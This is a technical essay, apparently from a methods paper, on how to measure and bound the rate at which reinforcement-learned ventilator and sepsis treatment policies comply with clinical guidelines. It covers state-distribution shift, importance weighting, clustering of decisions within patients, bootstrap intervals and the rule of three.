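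The baseline also has a weakness, because it depends on how researchers divide up the settings. If den Hengst and colleagues had split the highest tidal-volume bin in two, there would be 392 actions, still with 72 allowed, and random choice would score 18%, even though the guideline and the range of possible treatments would be the same. A difference of a few percentage points in the baseline therefore means little, and the baseline is most useful for comparing rates from studies with different lists of actions.

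A guideline can also be much stricter in some states than in others, which the average number of allowed actions doesn't show. If the rules permitted one of the 343 actions in half of the states and all 343 in the other half, the average would be 172 and choosing actions at random would give a compliance rate of about 50%, but the guideline would test the policy in only half of the states.

### States in which the guideline is silent

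If researchers allow every action in states without a rule, c(s) is always 1 there. Let u be the weight of these silent states and let C₁ be the compliance rate in the states with a rule. Then:

C = u + (1 − u) C₁.

If 60% of states have no rule and are counted as compliant, and the policy complies in 80% of the rest, the overall compliance rate is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 92%. The violation rate is 20% among states with a rule, but only 8% among all states. A policy that always broke the rules would still score 60%.

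Silent states also make policies look more alike. If one policy complies 95% of the time where there is a rule and another complies 80% of the time, they differ by 15 points. With 60% silent states, their overall rates are 98% and 92%, only 6 points apart. If a study reports both the overall rate C and the fraction of silent states u, readers can calculate the compliance rate where there is a rule as C₁ = (C − u) / (1 − u).

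Researchers who audit care given by people usually leave out rules that do not apply. In *The quality of care delivered to residents in long-term care in Australia* (Hibbert, Molloy and colleagues, 2024), nurses checked the records of 294 residents against 236 indicators drawn from guidelines. One indicator was whether staff repositioned residents with a pressure injury at least every four hours. The nurses decided whether each indicator was relevant to the resident before judging whether the care met it. Adherence was 53.2%. If 60% of the checks had been irrelevant and had been counted as met, the same care would have scored 81%.

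Leaving silent states out is the better default for a learned policy too, since C₁ then describes only decisions that the guideline covers. The share of silent states should still appear next to C₁, because a C₁ of 99% is less impressive if the guideline covers only 5% of the decisions.

### Decisions and patients

C is a rate per decision. The share of patients whose treatment complies throughout can be much lower, because each decision is another chance of a violation. The longest treatment in the ventilator study had 20 steps. If a policy complies 99% of the time and the 20 decisions are independent, the chance that all of them comply is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%.

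Decisions for the same patient are rarely independent. If 1,000 patients have 20 decisions each, a compliance rate of 99% means 200 violations in 20,000 decisions. The share of patients without a violation can then range from 80%, if each violation happens to a different patient, to 99%, if all the violations happen to the same 10 patients. Assuming independence gives a figure near the bottom of this range.

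Violations by a deterministic policy tend to cluster, because the policy makes the same forbidden choice every time a patient is in the same state. A patient who stays at a plateau pressure of 34 for 20 decisions would receive 8 ml/kg each time. Clustering therefore exposes fewer patients to violations, but for much longer.

Suppose 1,000 patients each receive 20 treatment decisions, and 95% of all decisions follow the guideline. The other 5% are 1,000 violations, enough for every patient to have one, so the guaranteed minimum share of patients with no violations is zero. If decisions were independent, about 36% of patients would have no violations.

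Researchers can get a tighter estimate than these bounds if they know which states each patient passed through. For a stochastic policy that makes a fresh draw at each step, the chance that every choice along that path complies is the product of the c(s). In the worked example, if a patient has two decisions at a plateau pressure of 22 and one at 34, the chance that all three comply is 0.80 × 0.80 × 0.27, or 17%, while the average c(s) is 62%.

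Studies of human care combine decisions into one figure in several ways. *Is quality of colorectal cancer care good enough?*, a comparison of hospitals in Taiwan, uses two. One divides all the care patients received for an indicator by all the care the indicator recommended. The other calculates a percentage for each patient and then averages the percentages. *The Impact of Contact Isolation on the Quality of Inpatient Hospital Care* uses a stricter, all-or-none measure, in which an admission counts as adherent only if the patient received every item.

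The compliance rate can vary widely with the method of calculation, even for two patients. Suppose one patient has 20 decisions, all compliant, and the other has 4, of which 2 comply. The rate per decision is 22 out of 24, or 92%. The average of the two patients' rates is 75%, because the short treatment counts as much as the long one. The all-or-none rate, which is the share of patients whose decisions all comply, is 50%.

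The gap is also large in practice. In *Combining QOF data with the care bundle approach*, a study of general practices, compliance with single indicators for diabetes care ranged from 82.9% to 98.5%, but only 58.4% of patients received all the care in the set. Sets with more items generally had lower all-or-none rates. Likewise, all-or-none rates for two ventilator policies are comparable only if their patients needed similar numbers of decisions. If each decision independently has a 99% chance of following the guideline, the chance of full compliance is 95% for a patient with 5 decisions and 82% for a patient with 20.

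### How long and how far outside the limit

A rate per decision counts every decision equally, even if some settings stay in place much longer than others. *MedGym* (Wang, Kawano and colleagues, 2026) tests treatment policies on simulated patients, and some of these policies choose how long to wait before the next decision, from half an hour to 36 hours. A simulated treatment lasts 96 hours and involves up to 20 decisions. If one of 20 decisions puts a forbidden setting in place for 36 hours, the policy violates the guideline in 5% of decisions but for 37.5% of the treatment time.

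Wang and colleagues therefore measure safety by time, reporting the share of time that blood lactate stays below 4 mmol/L in simulated sepsis patients. This measures the patient's condition, so it is not a compliance rate in the sense used here, but researchers can weight forbidden actions by time in the same way.

Nor does the plain rate distinguish a tidal volume of 8.6 ml/kg from one of 15, since both exceed 8.5. To include the size of a violation, researchers can give each forbidden action a weight w(s, a) and calculate:

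V = Σ d(s) Σ π(a | s) w(s, a), where the inner sum runs over the forbidden actions in state s.

V is the ordinary violation rate if every weight is 1, and the average excess per decision if each weight is the distance from the limit. In the worked example, 10 ml/kg is 1.5 ml/kg above the limit at a plateau pressure of 22 or 28. At 34, the limit is 6 ml/kg, so 8 ml/kg is 2 too high and 10 ml/kg is 4 too high. The average excess is 0.49 ml/kg for the stochastic policy, two thirds of it from patients at 34, and 0.40 ml/kg for the deterministic policy.

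Policies can rank differently when they are compared by how far they exceed the limit instead of how often. A policy that exceeds the limit by 0.5 ml/kg in 10% of decisions has an average excess of 0.05 ml/kg. Another that exceeds it by 5 ml/kg in 2% of decisions has an average excess of 0.10 ml/kg, although it breaks the rule a fifth as often.

How useful a distance is depends on the limits it is measured from. Wang and colleagues simulate patients with low blood pressure and set a target range of 65 to 80 mmHg, but their safety score counts only time below 65 as unsafe. Under one policy, the average pressure was 81, and time above 80 did not lower the score. This may be reasonable if low pressure is the main danger for these patients, but readers need to know that the score ignores the upper limit.

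Combining different settings into one score is also difficult. A PEEP that is 2 cm of water too low and a tidal volume that is 2 ml/kg too high are both off by 2, but they are not necessarily equally harmful. Guidelines typically give limits but not how quickly harm grows beyond them, so somebody has to choose the weights. Clinicians could rate the possible violations, for instance by giving a forbidden drug combination a weight of 10 and a slightly high oxygen setting a weight of 1. The score then depends on their ratings as well as the guideline, so it is sensible to report the unweighted violation rate beside it.

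Wide bins make it hard to measure how far a policy exceeds a guideline limit. In the ventilator study, the tidal-volume limit is 8.5 ml/kg and the first forbidden bin runs from 10 to 12.5 ml/kg, so a policy that picks that bin exceeds the limit by anywhere from 1.5 to 4 ml/kg. Volumes between 8.5 and 10 ml/kg would count as no excess, because their bin is allowed.

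## Which patients' states does the rate average over?

A policy's compliance rate can vary greatly with the weights d(s), which together form the *state distribution*. The three main choices are to weight all distinct states equally, to weight each state by how often it occurs in held-out records, and to weight each state by how often patients would enter it if the policy chose their treatment.

Suppose a policy complies with the guideline 99% of the time in ordinary states but only 60% of the time in severe ones. Severe states account for 5% of the decisions in held-out records, but would account for 20% if the policy treated the patients, because some of its early choices make patients worse. Half of the distinct states are severe.

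| How often a state counts | Weight of severe states | Calculation | Compliance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every distinct state equally | 50% | 0.50 × 0.99 + 0.50 × 0.60 | 79.5% |
| As often as in held-out records | 5% | 0.95 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.60 | 97.05% |
| As often as under the policy | 20% | 0.80 × 0.99 + 0.20 × 0.60 | 91.2% |

The violation rate is 2.95% in the held-out records and 8.8% in the states the policy would produce, so the held-out rate understates violations by a factor of about three. The held-out rate could also overstate violations. If the policy kept patients healthier than the clinicians did, and severe states fell to 2% of decisions, the violation rate in the policy's own states would be 1.8%.

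A hospital that wants to let the policy choose treatments needs the rate for the states patients would reach under the policy. The held-out rate is right for a silent trial, in which a computer records the policy's advice but nobody sees it, because clinicians still determine which states patients reach. If clinicians follow some of the advice, neither rate is exactly right.

Equal weights don't describe any real group of patients, and the result depends on how researchers divide up the states. If only 65 of 650 states were severe, equal weighting would give 95.1% instead of 79.5%. Equal weights keep rare states from disappearing in the average, but publishing c(s) for those states shows them more directly. With continuous measurements, almost every recorded state is distinct, so counting each one once gives nearly the same result as the held-out weights.

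### An ambiguity in the ventilator study

The formula in *Learning to Behave* divides the sum of the c(s) values by |S|, the number of states in a set S, but it is unclear which states S contains. Earlier in the chapter, S is the set of all environment states, which in this study are the 650 clusters of patient conditions. If S has the same meaning in the formula, every cluster gets equal weight. A cluster with 3 decisions in the test data would then count as much as one with 300. The average is about 43 decisions per cluster.

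Alternatively, den Hengst may have meant S to be the list of states in the test data, repeats included. In the extended abstract, den Hengst and colleagues label the compliance plot as test-set results. The plot also includes a figure for the clinicians, which the thesis describes as coming from their actions in the test set. Counting actual decisions gives more weight to common states. If the figures for the learned policies weighted all states equally, they would be calculated on a different basis from the clinicians' figure.

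This evidence favours the held-out weights but doesn't prove that the researchers used them. The label also covers the plots of estimated reward, so it may be weak evidence of how they calculated compliance. Neither the thesis chapter nor the extended abstract links to the study's code, which could settle the question.

The ambiguity doesn't affect the study's main result. Policies that learned with the forbidden actions already removed comply in every state, so they score 100% whatever the weights. The random baseline of 21% doesn't depend on the weights either. The weights could change the scores of the unconstrained policies and those filtered only after learning, since their compliance can vary from state to state.

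### Why held-out records contain the clinicians' states

Held-out patients are new to the policy, but clinicians treated them the same way as the patients in the training data. A patient's first state is mostly independent of the policy, because it describes the patient before the policy makes any decisions. The second recorded state depends on how the patient's body responded to the settings the clinicians chose. If the policy had chosen other settings, that state and every later one might have been different.

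In symbols, let dₜ(s) be the share of patients in state s at decision t, and let P(s′ | s, a) be the chance that action a takes a patient from state s to state s′. Then:

dₜ₊₁(s′) = Σ dₜ(s) π(a | s) P(s′ | s, a), summed over all states s and actions a.

This equation gives the distribution of states in the records when π is the behaviour policy, and the distribution of states patients would reach under the learned policy when π is the learned policy. The two distributions start out the same, but each step can make them differ more.

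A policy may lead patients into states that the records don't contain. Roggeveen, el Hassouni and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement learning for intensive care medicine*, explain that too low a PEEP can let the lung collapse, which lowers the oxygen in the blood. If clinicians always raise the PEEP within four hours when this happens, the records contain no patients who have spent twelve hours with a collapsing lung and a low PEEP. A policy that keeps the PEEP low could produce such patients, and we couldn't use held-out records to check what it does next.

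This gap is easy to overlook when states are clusters, because the program assigns each new patient to the nearest of the 650 clusters even if the patient resembles none of them. The policy therefore always outputs a treatment, and c(s) always has a value, but that value may come from a cluster of much healthier patients.

Roggeveen and colleagues worked with hourly decisions for Covid-19 patients and let their policy move PEEP or FiO2 by only one step from the current setting. This limit has different effects in historical records and in use. In the records, the current setting is always the one the clinicians chose, so a policy that always recommends a higher PEEP would be one step above the clinicians' setting each hour. In use, the policy would start each hour from its own last choice and could reach the highest PEEP within a few hours.

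There is some evidence of such drift in sepsis treatment. *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* tests policies learned from 18,923 intensive care stays. One was learned with conservative Q-learning, which lowers the estimated value of actions that are rare in the records. This policy agreed with clinicians 79% of the time, but in simulated treatment it brought patients into states unlike those in the records. When the researchers also penalised unfamiliar combinations of states and actions, the simulated patients stayed close to the records and agreement rose to 91%. The evidence for drift is a two-dimensional plot of simulated states, so it does not show how often real patients would end up in unfamiliar states.

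### How far apart can two rates be?

Two compliance rates can differ only if the state distributions differ and c(s) varies between states. Total variation distance measures the first of these. For distributions d and d′, it is half the sum of the absolute differences in weight:

TV = ½ Σ |d(s) − d′(s)|.

The total variation distance (TV) between two distributions is the share of the total weight that has to move to turn one into the other. In the worked example, severe states go from 5% to 20% and ordinary states from 95% to 80%, so TV is 0.15.

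Let m be the lowest value of c(s) and M the highest. The difference between the two rates is:

C − C′ = Σ (d(s) − d′(s)) c(s) = Σ (d(s) − d′(s)) (c(s) − m).

Subtracting m changes nothing because both sets of weights add up to 1. States with more weight in d than in d′ have a total excess weight of TV, and each unit of that weight adds at most M − m. All other states add zero or less. The same argument works with d and d′ swapped, so:

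|C − C′| ≤ TV × (M − m).

In the example, this gives 0.15 × (0.99 − 0.60) = 0.0585, or 5.85 percentage points. That is exactly the gap between 97.05% and 91.2%, because c(s) takes only two values and all the shifted weight moves from one to the other.

With more states, the actual difference is often much smaller than the bound. The policy that chose among four tidal volumes had c(s) values of 80%, 97% and 27% at plateau pressures of 22, 28 and 34. If a fifth of the weight moves from 22 to 28, the bound allows a change of 14 points, but the rate rises by only 3.4 points. The bound is larger because it also covers the case where the weight moves between the states with the lowest and highest c(s).

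The bound is useful when researchers have only the held-out rate and want to know how wrong it could be. If they believe that at most 10% of the weight would move, the rate in the first example could fall by at most 3.9 points, to 93.15%. For a deterministic policy, c(s) is either 0 or 1, so a 10% shift could lower the rate by as much as 10 points. When researchers look for the lowest c(s), they must also include states outside the records. They can check every state if there are 650 of them, but usually not if the policy is a neural network that takes continuous measurements as input.

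### How small departures can add up

In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) derived a limit on the harm caused by early mistakes in a program trained to copy an expert. In the states the expert visits, the program makes a mistake with an average probability of ε per step. Until its first mistake, it visits the same states as the expert. Afterwards it may be in unfamiliar states and, in the worst case, get every remaining step wrong.

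In a task with T steps and a chance ε of a first mistake at each step, the chance of making any mistake is at most Tε, and a first mistake can lead to at most T wrong steps. The expected number of wrong steps is therefore at most T²ε. With 20 steps and a 1% chance at each, that limit is 4 wrong steps, compared with 0.2 if mistakes did not lead to further mistakes.

In this formula, ε is the rate at which the policy departs from the expert, so the rate at which it violates the guideline should not be used in its place. Suppose a policy complies with the guideline in 99% of held-out decisions but chooses different settings from the clinicians in 40% of them. All of those different choices, including those the guideline allows, can change the patient's later states.

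Their argument carries over if we keep departures and violations separate. Let δ be the average chance, at each step in the records, that the policy departs from the clinicians. If both spread their choices over several actions, δ is the average total variation distance between their action probabilities. By decision t, the policy has had t − 1 chances to depart, so its state distribution differs from the clinicians' by at most (t − 1)δ. The compliance rates at that decision then differ by at most (t − 1)δ × (M − m).

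With δ at 1% and c(s) between 60% and 99%, the difference at the 20th decision is at most 7.4 percentage points. With δ at 40%, (t − 1)δ exceeds 1 by the fourth decision, so the limit on drift is uninformative. Learned treatment policies often differ from clinicians that much, because researchers want them to improve on current practice.

These limits assume that a departure is never undone. But a patient who receives slightly more oxygen for four hours may soon return to the same state as before, so drift can be much smaller than the worst case. Drift also cannot lower the compliance rate of a policy that complies in every possible state.

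Cloete, Vertovec and Abate (2025), in *SPoRt*, limit the chance that a whole sequence of decisions contains any violation. They require that a new policy never gives an action more than α times the probability given by a base policy whose violation risk is known. Any sequence of events over T steps is then at most αᵀ times as likely as under the base policy, and so is a violation. The result applies to control problems in general and doesn't require a model of how the environment responds.

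Over 20 steps, α = 1.1 multiplies the limit by 6.7, so a 1% risk could become 6.7%. With α = 1.5, the factor is over 3,000, and the limit on the risk exceeds 100%. If a deterministic policy picks an action that clinicians chose 10% of the time, α is already 10. Cloete and colleagues recommend the bound for short tasks.

### Estimating the policy's own states

Researchers who want an estimate instead of a worst case have to use records of patients treated by the clinicians to work out which states the policy would produce.

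#### Weighting earlier decisions

Importance weighting gives more weight to patients whose treatment resembled the policy's choices. To weight a patient's state, researchers divide the policy's probability of each earlier recorded action by the clinicians' probability of it, then multiply the ratios. Suppose the policy would have chosen a patient's first two recorded actions with probabilities of 60% and 30%, and the clinicians' probabilities were 20% and 30%. The patient's third state then gets a weight of (60/20) × (30/30) = 3.

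Only earlier decisions need this weight. At the current decision, c(s) sums the policy's probabilities over all allowed actions, so it doesn't matter which action the clinicians took. The compliance rate at the first decision needs no correction, and the rate at the second needs only one ratio. Reporting compliance separately for each decision would show readers which figures depend least on the weighting.

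The method becomes less reliable as treatment goes on. If a patient's ratio is 2 at each of ten decisions, that patient gets a weight of 1,024 and can dominate the estimate. For a deterministic policy, a patient's weight drops to zero as soon as the clinicians choose an action other than the policy's. Roggeveen and colleagues warn of extreme bias and variance when the recommended actions are rare in the records.

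Weighting also can't create missing states. If no clinician ever left a patient on low PEEP for twelve hours, the data contain no such patient to weight more heavily. The probabilities of the clinicians' actions are estimates, and they can be wrong if clinicians reacted to something the state leaves out, such as how a patient looked.

Treatment length causes a further problem. *Learning to Behave* uses a version of importance weighting that compares patients whose treatments lasted equally long and keeps each length's share the same as in the records. But a policy that takes patients off the ventilator sooner would change those shares.

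#### Weighting states directly

Researchers do not need the long products of ratios if they can estimate the ratio of each state's frequency under the policy to its frequency in the records. In the worked example, this ratio is 0.20 / 0.05 = 4 for severe states and 0.80 / 0.95 = 0.84 for ordinary ones. Multiplying the held-out weights by these ratios gives the policy's own rate of 91.2%.

Nachum, Chow and colleagues (2019) developed a method of this kind in *DualDICE*. It requires the weight of each state to equal the weight of new patients who start there plus the weight of patients who arrive from other states under the policy. The method searches for ratios that satisfy this condition in the recorded data, and it doesn't need the clinicians' action probabilities. Two patients in the same state get the same ratio even if different treatments led them there.

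This avoids giving one patient an enormous weight just because the treatment was long. But it works only if the state contains everything relevant from the patient's history. If twelve hours of low PEEP have weakened a patient in a way the state doesn't capture, the method treats that patient like everyone else in the state. The method also can't add states that are missing from the records, because any finite ratio times a share of zero is still zero. Finally, it was designed for a long-run average that gives less weight to later steps, whereas ventilator treatment has a definite end.

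#### Learning how patients respond

Researchers can also estimate the probabilities P(s′ | s, a) from the records and use them to simulate treatment under the policy. *Matching-Based Off-Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning Applied to Mechanical Ventilation* (2024) uses a model of patients' responses, based on the same database as the ventilator study, to evaluate whether policies raise blood oxygen while avoiding aggressive settings. To measure compliance, researchers would average c(s) over the simulated decisions.

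The main difficulty is the number of possible combinations. The ventilator study has 650 states and 343 actions, which make 222,950 pairs, but it recorded only 165,275 decisions. Each pair can also lead to many different next states. A model has to fill the gaps with data from similar patients or similar settings, and these are least similar where the policy departs most from the clinicians.

The rate can be estimated without simulating each patient. Den Hengst and colleagues estimated survival with fitted Q evaluation, which learns to predict the total future reward if the policy makes all later decisions. The same method could estimate violations if the reward were 1 for every forbidden action and 0 otherwise. Applied to patients' first states, without discounting later steps, it would give the expected number of violations per treatment. Dividing that by the expected number of decisions,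 estimated in the same way, would give a rate.

The ventilator study's model-based survival estimates describe what would happen if the policy treated patients from the first decision onwards, so they are based on the states patients would reach under the policy. Its compliance rates are based either on the states patients reached under clinicians' care or on equally weighted clusters. The study's high compliance and good estimated survival therefore don't describe the same course of treatment.

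Fitted Q evaluation must still estimate what happens after treatments that nobody recorded. If a program's initial estimate is zero for every pair of state and treatment, it will keep predicting no future violations for any pair missing from the records. Researchers should therefore report how many of the policy's decisions rely on pairs with few or no records. The sepsis study that penalised unfamiliar combinations has a classifier for detecting them, which could also be used to count these decisions.

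#### Testing on simulated patients

Wang and colleagues evaluate policies in a closed loop, where the policy's choice changes the simulated patient and the policy then responds to that change. For sepsis, they built a separate simulator for each of 770 patients, combining simple physiological equations with a neural network fitted to that patient's record. They excluded 70 patients when training the shared policies, then simulated 96 hours of treatment for each of those patients.

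In these simulations, policies trained on other patients and acting at fixed intervals kept blood lactate below 4 mmol/L 89% of the time on average. Researchers could measure compliance by checking every simulated choice against the treatments the guideline allows. The rate would then average over the states the policy produced, including those missing from the original records.

The usefulness of such a rate depends on the simulator. Each patient's record contains the response to only one sequence of treatments, and Wang and colleagues stress that reproducing that response does not prove that the simulator responds correctly to other treatments. Records from a second hospital would not solve this, because they also lack the outcomes of treatments that patients did not receive. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend their simulators for comparing algorithms, not for predicting the effects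 of treatment on real patients.

An independently tested model of the lungs could help with ventilator settings, but repeating the calculation with several plausible simulators would still be wise. If compliance stays between 96% and 98% in all of them, errors in the simulated responses probably have little effect on the rate. If it ranges from 80% to 98%, the held-out rate alone is not a good guide to compliance in use.

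### Other hospitals and later years

Den Hengst and colleagues randomly split their data into training, validation and test sets 20 times. In every split, the training and test patients came from the same five intensive care units and the same years, 2001 to 2012. We could not conclude from similar results across the 20 splits that the policy would comply equally often in another hospital or in 2026.

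Splitting the data by year or by hospital would be a better test. The thesis notes that the ventilation guideline was entering practice while the database was being compiled, so patients from later years had probably received different ventilator settings before a given decision. Roggeveen and colleagues used data from 25 Dutch intensive care units and two waves of Covid-19. Such data would let researchers train a policy on the first wave and calculate its compliance on the second, or leave out one hospital at a time.

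A change in the mix of patients is the easiest to correct for. If 30% of decisions in a new hospital concern severe states, the policy from the worked example would have a held-out rate of 0.70 × 0.99 + 0.30 × 0.60 = 87.3%. The new hospital can calculate this before it runs the policy if the original study published separate rates for ordinary and severe states. The calculation assumes that severe patients are alike in both hospitals, so the 60% may not apply if the new hospital's severe patients are much sicker.

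The result of Cloete and colleagues also applies when a policy moves to a hospital with a different mix of starting states. If no starting state is more than twice as common in the new hospital as in the original one, the chance that a course of treatment includes a guideline violation at most doubles. This holds only if the policy stays the same and patients respond to treatment in the same way.

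Even if patients at a new hospital are identical on arrival, the held-out rate can change because clinicians there treat them differently. The rate over the states patients reach under the policy need not change, because the policy would choose the settings instead of those clinicians. A policy could therefore have a lower held-out rate at the new hospital but follow the guideline just as often in use.

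Hospitals can also record different measurements, or record them less often, so the policy may put similar patients into different states. Roggeveen and colleagues point out that local guidelines differ as well. If the new hospital allows different settings, the compliance rate can change even if the policy makes the same choices for the same patients. Researchers can separate these causes by scoring the policy in the new hospital twice, once with the original rules and once with the local ones.

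### Rates for groups of patients

Researchers can group patients by severity and by time since ventilation began, because drift is likely to affect sicker patients and later decisions most. If the guideline was written for ARDS, they should also separate patients with ARDS from the rest. They should choose the groups before seeing the results and report the number of patients in each, since rates for small groups are uncertain.

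A rate for a whole group can hide large differences between patients. In the sepsis simulations by Wang and colleagues, patients spent an average of 89% of the time at safe lactate levels, with a standard deviation of 29 percentage points across patients. The largest standard deviation possible with that average is about 31 points, which would occur if every patient were at either 0% or 100%. Most of the simulated patients must therefore have been below the lactate limit nearly all the time, while a few were above it for most of their treatment.

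## How certain is an estimated compliance rate?

If a few patients account for most of a policy's violations, the estimated compliance rate depends on whether those patients happen to be in the test data. Training adds uncertainty because the same method can produce a different policy when trained on other records or from another random start, as it did in the sepsis study by Gottesman and colleagues. Errors in the recorded measurements or the encoded rules can also make the estimate wrong.

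If a hospital plans to use one particular policy, the interval around its estimate only has to reflect how much that policy's compliance rate might differ with other patients. A researcher who claims that a learning method produces compliant policies also has to include the variation between training runs. Neither interval covers the error from averaging over the wrong patient states.

### Decisions for the same patient

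A patient's condition and ventilator settings often change little in four hours, so a policy that breaks the guideline at one decision is likely to break it at the next. Clinicians' decisions cluster in the same way. UMEM's *Educational Pearls*, a teaching site for emergency doctors, summarises a study of patients with acute lung injury in 13 Baltimore intensive care units. In that study, 37% of patients never received lung-protective ventilation, although 41% of all recorded settings were protective. The median patient had eight recorded settings. If the settings had been independent, a patient with eight would have had a 1.5% chance of never receiving a protective one (0.59⁸). Even if every patient below the median had had only one recorded setting, the expected share of patients who never received a protective one would have been about 30%.

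The *design effect* measures how much information this clustering costs. If every patient has m decisions, it is:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

Here ρ is the correlation between the c(s) values of two decisions for the same patient. It is 0 if those values are no more alike than the values for different patients, and 1 if they are always identical. With 20 decisions per patient and ρ = 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7. A test set of 28,000 decisions, about the size of the one in the ventilator study, then carries as much information as about 4,200 independent decisions (28,000 / 6.7).

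The table shows the effect on a deterministic policy with an estimated compliance rate of 95%, tested on 1,400 patients with 20 decisions each.

| Correlation within patients | Design effect | Equivalent independent decisions | 95% interval, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 28,000 | ±0.3 |
| 0.1 | 2.9 | 9,700 | ±0.4 |
| 0.3 | 6.7 | 4,200 | ±0.7 |
| 0.6 | 12.4 | 2,300 | ±0.9 |
| 1 | 20 | 1,400 | ±1.1 |

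With this many patients, the interval is fairly narrow even in the last row. Clustering matters more for small groups. For 50 patients with severe lung disease, a correlation of 0.3 widens the interval from ±1.4 to ±3.5 points.

The correlation of 0.3 is an illustration, and researchers can estimate it for their own policy from its c(s) values. Treatments in the ventilator study averaged about 16 decisions rather than 20, which would lower the design effect to about 5.4.

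### Resampling whole patients

A bootstrap can account for clustering without a formula. Researchers draw patients at random from the test set, with replacement, until the sample has as many patients as the test set. They include all of a patient's decisions each time that patient is drawn. They then calculate the compliance rate for the sample and repeat the procedure, say 2,000 times. The range containing the middle 95% of these rates is the 95% confidence interval.

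Suppose a test set has three patients. Anna has 20 decisions, all compliant. Ben has 10, of which 5 comply, and Carla has 5, all compliant. The estimated rate is 30 out of 35, or 86%. If resampling the patients draws Anna once and Ben twice, the rate is 30 out of 40, or 75%. If it draws Anna twice and Carla once, the rate is 100%. Three patients are too few for a usable interval, but the wide variation between draws correctly reflects how much the estimate depends on Ben.

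The middle 95% of the results runs from 50% to 100%. Drawing single decisions instead would give a range of only about 74% to 97%. With a design effect of 6.7, an interval from single decisions is too narrow by a factor of √6.7, or about 2.6.

Researchers should resample patients rather than episodes of ventilation. An appendix to *Learning to Behave* lists 8,799 episodes from 7,659 patients, so resampling episodes would treat some patients as two or more people. Researchers who reweight the records towards the states the policy would reach should recalculate the weights in every resample, because the weights are estimates too.

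This bootstrap keeps the policy fixed, so it doesn't capture variation from training. To include that variation, researchers also have to resample the training patients and train a new policy on each resample.

### When a test finds no violations

The bootstrap can't estimate uncertainty if the test set contains no violations, because every resample then also has a compliance rate of 100%. The interval has zero width whether the test set has 10 patients or 10,000.

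Surgeons have the same problem when they report a series of operations without a complication. Eypasch (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommends a rule that the statistician Hanley published in 1983. If the event occurs in none of n independent cases, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/n. The limit is the highest true risk p at which a record with no events is still plausible, meaning that it has at least a 5% chance. The chance of no event in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ, and setting this to 5% gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n when n is above 30.

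Eypasch applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations on the appendix and gallbladder, none of which reported a major blood vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb. Depending on the series, the data were still compatible with a risk of 0.4% to 12%.

If a treatment policy is tested on 300 patients without a violation, the 95% upper limit on the share of patients who would experience at least one violation is 3/300, or 1%. If each patient had 20 decisions, those 6,000 decisions may not be independent, so counting them as separate cases could give a limit that is too low, 0.05%. Suppose the policy breaks the guideline at all 20 decisions for 1% of patients and never for anyone else. Its violation rate is 1%, twenty times that limit, yet a test on 300 patients would still find no violations about 5% of the time. Testing the same 300 patients at more decisions would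 not help, because they may not include any of the rare patients for whom the policy fails.

To bring the limit down to 0.1%, researchers would need to check about 3,000 patients and find no violations. The sample would also have to represent the patients the policy will treat.

### Policies that comply by construction

A policy's compliance rate is certain if the policy cannot choose a forbidden action. In one version of the ventilator policy, the program sets the value of every forbidden action to minus infinity during learning, so these actions have a probability of exactly zero. The compliance rate is therefore 100% even for patients on whom the policy has not been tested, and a zero-width confidence interval is correct.

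Researchers can sometimes reach the same certainty without a filter. If a policy is a table with one row for each of 650 clusters, they can check every row against the allowed set. The rule of three applies when a policy has too many possible inputs to check, such as a neural network that reads continuous measurements.

den Hengst and colleagues describe their method as offering "guideline compliance guarantees". According to *Learning to Behave*, the guarantee requires the training data to contain at least one allowed action for every state. Otherwise the unconstrained fallback policy takes over. The violation rate is then the share of decisions that go to the fallback times the fallback's own violation rate. If it makes 2% of the decisions and picks a forbidden action in 40% of them, the violation rate is 0.8%. Both figures are estimates from a sample of patients, and the second may come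 from very few of them.

The guarantee also depends on the encoded rules and the inputs being correct. If the rules allow 8 ml/kg up to a plateau pressure of 30, and a patient's record shows 28 when the true pressure is 33, the filter will allow 8 ml/kg. Fixed limits on the settings avoid this problem but still depend on the patient's ideal body weight, which is used to convert millilitres per kilogram into the volume the ventilator delivers. *Back to basics* (Varley, Starba and Revill, 2021) checked 21 ventilated patients in a British hospital and found that staff had entered this weight incorrectly for four of them. With so few patients, the true share could be from 5.5% to 41.9%. If staff enter 75 kg for a patient whose ideal weight is 65 kg, a setting of 8 ml/kg delivers 600 ml, which is 9.2 ml/kg of the correct weight.

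### Twenty splits of the same patients

Den Hengst and colleagues used 60% of the data for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing in each of their 20 random splits. They calculated their published intervals by bootstrapping the mean of the 20 results, which resamples splits rather than patients. The thesis calls the units being split "samples", which could be patients, treatments or single decisions. Whole treatments seem most likely, because some of the study's survival estimates need complete ones. Even then, a patient with two treatments could be in both the training and test data.

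The 20 results are not independent, because any two test sets share, on average, a fifth of their members, and any two training sets share 60%. The usual standard error of a mean divides the standard deviation of the results by the square root of their number, so increasing the number of splits from 20 to 2,000 would make the interval a tenth as wide, even with no new patients.

Dietterich (1998) found that a common test for comparing two learning algorithms over several random splits of the data was likely to detect a difference where none existed. He concluded that researchers should never use it.

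Nadeau and Bengio, in *Inference for the Generalization Error*, derived a correction. Suppose the J results all have variance σ² and any two of them have correlation r. The variance of their mean is then σ²(r + (1 − r)/J). Researchers don't know σ², and the sample variance s² of the results underestimates it, because correlated results lie closer together. On average, s² equals σ²(1 − r). Dividing one expression by the other gives:

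variance of the mean = s² × (1/J + r/(1 − r)).

The correlation r is hard to estimate, so Nadeau and Bengio approximate it by the share of the data in the test set. With n₁ cases for training and n₂ for testing, r/(1 − r) becomes n₂/n₁. For the ventilator study, the corrected standard error is √((1/20 + 0.2/0.6) / (1/20)) ≈ 2.8 times the usual one.

Suppose the compliance rates from the 20 splits have a mean of 60% and a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The usual 95% interval is about ±0.9 points, and the corrected interval is about ±2.4 points.

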